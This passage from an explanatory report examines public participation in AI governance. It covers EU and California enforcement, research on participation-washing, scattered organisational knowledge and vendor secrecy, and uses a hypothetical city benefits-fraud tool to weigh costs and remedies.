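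| EU rules and code, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall a model |

For a company with sales of 20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of annual sales, while the EU's is 3%, or 600 million. A company in a close race might well treat California's penalty as a business expense.

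The Commission can also act against a developer that has kept all its promises. It can demand new safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises serious concern about an EU-wide risk, even if that risk was not in the developer's framework. It has been able to enforce such demands only since August 2026, and it has yet to show whether it would take a popular model off the market.

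## What stands in the way in practice?

The European Commission can compel a developer to answer its questions. Most people whom organisations consult about AI cannot do this, and they usually become involved after someone else has decided what the system is for.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers whose authors said they had involved stakeholders in designing an AI system. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects. They helped set the system's scope and purpose in only eight, and had some say over the model itself, such as which details it used or what score would trigger a decision, in eight. Three projects involved community members from start to finish, and none let participants rule out AI.

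That last finding partly reflects how the reviewers chose papers, because a project whose participants rejected AI would rarely lead to a paper about designing an AI system. But researchers met the same participants more than once in only 18 projects, which also suggests that few participants had much influence. A claimant in a typical project could improve the letter telling her about a flag, but could not question whether a flag should hold up her rent.

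People took part in defining the problem in 85 of the 131 projects that Mushkani mapped in 2026. This looks more encouraging than what Delgado and colleagues found, but it is not evidence of progress, because Mushkani left out projects without documented influence, while Delgado and colleagues included any that described using participatory methods. Even among Mushkani's projects, people took part in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine.

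One proposed answer is to hold the discussion earlier. Mushkani points to the *Situate AI Guidebook*, a toolkit that helps public agencies discuss a proposed system with several groups at an early stage. The city could use it before inviting bids for the fraud tool, but using it wouldn't oblige a manager to accept a refusal.

### Participation-washing

Critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation claims that people shaped a system over which they had little influence. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) summarises a distinction by Mona Sloane and colleagues between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A company that trains a model on people's data without asking them is using their work. A single focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which people help decide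 whether to build the system.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues add that a community may help improve a product that later harms it. For instance, people who teach a speech system to understand their dialect may also make their calls easier to monitor.

Some researchers defend limited consultation. One told Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. That is right for modest purposes. For example, two hours with a dozen claimants could show the city that they don't understand its letter, and the city could rewrite it that week.

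Delgado and colleagues reply that limited participation can be worse than none. It may exploit the participants or replace a process that would have given them more say. Amsterdam said in its summary that citizen participation had played a crucial role in developing the model, although the Participation Council had advised the city to abandon it. The defence of limited consultation justifies holding a workshop, but it does not justify telling the public that claimants supported the result.

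Mushkani suggests that any project claiming to be participatory should record at least the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how. For the two-hour workshop, the city would have to record that 12 claimants commented on the wording of a letter and had no say in buying the tool. This wouldn't give the claimants more influence, but it would make clear that the workshop did not amount to consent.

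### What company staff say about cost and incentives

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of them at companies developing AI. The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release, so they describe an earlier period of the industry.

The staff generally approved of public participation but found it slow, expensive and hard to justify to colleagues. Often nobody was clearly responsible for it, and those who took it on got little recognition. One wanted to do more but expected work on the truthfulness of language models to take priority. Another recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Most could list methods they had heard of more easily than methods they had used, even though the researchers had mainly approached people interested in the subject.

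Consultation has since become more common. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* reports that every major AI lab now conducts some form of it. But companies still seem to choose whom to consult according to their commercial aims. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, such as the city's applicants, but only 11% had involved them.

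None of the ten interviewees described working with users or affected people to decide what a system was for. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared only about bad publicity. The interviewees were mostly men in the United Kingdom and were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so such collaboration may be even rarer elsewhere.

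Judging by the survey, legal requirements might change companies' behaviour. Only 28% of respondents involved stakeholders to meet such requirements, but those who did ranked this second among their reasons. Kallina and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory assessment at the very start of a project, in which a company would report how it had agreed the system's objective with affected people. This would expose a company that had asked nobody, but a company could still comply by holding a meeting that changed nothing, unless someone outside the company had the power to reject its report.

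### Models built for nobody in particular

The city at least knows who will apply for housing benefit, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot identify an affected community to consult, because it doesn't know whether the model will be used in a benefits office, in a hospital or on a teenager's phone.

Developers have tried asking the general public. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. It kept rules that had wide support and left out divisive ones, such as whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. The participants had no say over whether to build the model, what data to use or who could buy it.

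Suresh and colleagues use the term "participatory ceiling" for the limit on people's influence over a general-purpose model. The limit exists partly because a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control, and partly because the questions people are asked are too abstract. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but she has much less to base an answer on if a developer asks whether a model should value respect above clarity.

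They propose moving participation closer to where people use the model. They would add a "subfloor" between the general model and the finished product. This would be an organisation for one sector, in which professionals and affected groups maintain shared data, tests and rules. Their health care example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups would pool recordings of different dialects and identify dangers to test for. Patients and staff at each hospital could then use the results to decide whether they wanted the software in the consulting room.

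Benefits offices and claimants' organisations could do the same with a shared set of test applications and a standard contract. Twenty cities with 20,000 applications a year each would also have 400,000 together, enough to detect some harms too rare for one city to notice.

The examples are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues concede that extra layers could blur responsibility. They compare this to the problem of dividing responsibility between an app store and the companies that sell through it. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the developer, the sector organisation and the company that built the chatbot could each blame the others. A sector organisation also can't change the underlying model unless its members buy enough to influence the developer. And a person who confides in a chatbot at home doesn't belong to a hospital or city that could represent her.

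### Knowledge that never reaches the decision

Even when people agree who should answer for a system, the facts they need may be spread across different people. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that an organisation can have all the knowledge needed to recognise a harm while the person making the decision lacks it.

His example is an imaginary insurer. A data engineer adds information about customers' neighbourhoods because it improves the predictions. That information is closely correlated with race and income. The lawyers know that using race to set prices is often illegal, and the marketing department has promised customers fairness, but neither knows what the engineer has added. The engineer may see it only as useful data. If she raises a concern, managers may respond by asking for another measurement, or pass the concern to lawyers who don't understand the software.

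Gogoll illustrates the combined effect with invented numbers. Suppose a decision has ten ethically important aspects. Somebody in the organisation has the facts needed to see six of them, staff recognise three, and managers act on one. The share that affects the decision is:

6/10 × 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/10

Gogoll concludes that no single measure, such as ethics training or a reporting channel, can close the gap. That is true in his example, but one measure could still narrow the gap considerably. If managers had to act on every concern that staff recognised, three aspects would affect the decision instead of one. If staff were trained to recognise all six but managers still acted on a third of them, only two would. With different numbers, training could help more than the requirement on managers, and Gogoll offers no measurements from real organisations.

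Gogoll analyses a single organisation, but supply chains probably make the problem worse. He cites research by Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers working on one component tend to hold another team, a supplier or a customer responsible for harm. In the city's case, the vendor's engineer might know that the tool treats a missing payslip as a month without income. A welfare adviser might know that agency cleaners often get their payslips late. Together they could predict that the tool will flag many honest cleaners, but they work for different organisations and may never meet.

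Consulting people doesn't guarantee such a meeting either. A researcher told Delgado and colleagues that user research specialists had talked to participants a lot, but added, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

Gogoll proposes a "translation layer", a regular practice that brings technical and practical knowledge together, helps engineers recognise what is ethically important in their work, and gives their concerns weight. The city's contract could require the vendor's engineers to meet the claimants' panel twice a year and explain how the tool handles missing, late or contradictory information. It could also require the vendor to report any change to the underlying model.

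### Secrets

A vendor may refuse to explain such details because they are trade secrets. A company may even keep secret how it consults people. One person told Groves and colleagues that publishing a company's participatory methods might give away intellectual property.

Outsiders can learn something about a system without seeing inside it. Suresh and colleagues observe that payment companies test their fraud detection privately, so wrongly declined payments get little outside scrutiny. They suggest that people from high-risk groups make test payments, and that a hotline collect complaints. The city's panel could submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail. This would show whether the tool treated the two applicants differently, but not why.

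Some secrecy is reasonable. Applicants' files are private, and a published list of everything that triggers a flag would help people who are cheating. The panel's technical adviser could inspect the tool under a confidentiality agreement, but might then be able to tell members only that the tool had a fault, not what it was. The city should therefore list beforehand what the vendor can't keep secret, such as error rates for each group and the date and purpose of every update.

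A dispute in Houston shows how a court can deal with a software vendor's secrecy. The city's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let part of the teachers' lawsuit go to trial. He reasoned that if secret calculations made fair treatment impossible, the remedy was to stop using them for such decisions, not to make SAS reveal its secrets. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

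This approach makes the buyer, who can choose another vendor, bear the consequences of a vendor's secrecy. But the teachers relied on a constitutional right to fair procedure that binds public bodies, so a private landlord's tenants could not have made the same argument.

### Representatives who last as long as the system

Somebody has to attend the panel's meetings, read the records and keep track of the vendor's promises for years. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), an interview study of how researchers recruit participants, reports that community organisations need money for their staff as well as for participants. One interviewee said there was little funding for maintaining systems. University projects are also hard to sustain, because grants end, students graduate and many collaborations last a single semester. Mushkani found end dates for only 29 of the 131 projects in his collection,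 so it can't show how long participation usually lasts.

A rough budget suggests that a city could afford it. Suppose the panel has 12 members who each work two days a month:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Members: 12 people × 24 days × 150 a day | 43,200 |
| Technical adviser: 40 days × 800 a day | 32,000 |
| Travel, childcare and interpreters | 25,000 |
| Total | 100,200 |

These prices are invented, but they add up to about 4% of the €2.4 million that Amsterdam hoped to save each year with Smart Check. The same cost would be a much heavier burden for a charity with a small AI project, as the researchers in Malawi found.

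Keeping the same members for the life of the tool would preserve their knowledge, but after five years some might no longer claim housing benefit, and others might have grown close to the managers they were supposed to question. With three-year terms and four new members each year, eight of the 12 would always have at least a year's experience. The city would also have to commit the money in advance, preferably through an independent body, so that it could not cut the panel's budget after a critical report.

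Organisations short of time are tempted to use substitutes for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers spoke for children and actors played patients. Other projects trained a model on people's preferences and let it vote for them. One researcher who did this found that many participants' priorities had changed considerably by the end of the process. A model of what claimants wanted in the first year would represent them poorly in the fourth, especially if the tool had changed too.

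### Which obstacles could money, law or bargaining power remove?

The table ranks the obstacles from easiest to hardest to remove. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested these remedies against one another.

| Obstacle | What would help most | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives lack pay and time | Money, committed for as long as the system runs | Members may grow close to the organisation |
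| Vendors keep secrets | Law, or a buyer willing to walk away | Some files must stay private |
| Organisations exaggerate participation | Law requiring a record of what people influenced | An honest record of very little influence |
| Companies gain little from consulting affected people | Law with penalties | Meetings held only to satisfy the law |
| Participants don't control scope | Bargaining power, or a legal right to refuse | Disputes over who represents whom |
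| Knowledge is scattered | Some of all three | Facts that nobody thinks to connect |
| General-purpose models have no identifiable community | Law, plus bargaining power in organised sectors | People who use a model on their own |

Money comes first because an organisation can pay a panel without giving up any control, but for the same reason, payment alone achieves little. Amsterdam, for example, could have paid its Participation Council generously and still gone ahead with the pilot.

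*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), another interview study, concludes that participatory ideals are "structurally unachievable in the status quo" without large changes such as regulation. This is too strong as a general rule, since Hollywood's writers and Te Hiku Media won some control without new AI laws. It is more accurate for benefit claimants, who would need a law and enough political support to stop legislators from delaying or repealing it, as they did in the EU and Colorado.

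The last two obstacles would partly remain even if claimants had a budget, full access and a veto. A panel with all three could still miss the problem with late payslips if neither the engineer nor the adviser thought to mention it. It also could do nothing for people elsewhere who use the same underlying model for purposes that its developer never considered.
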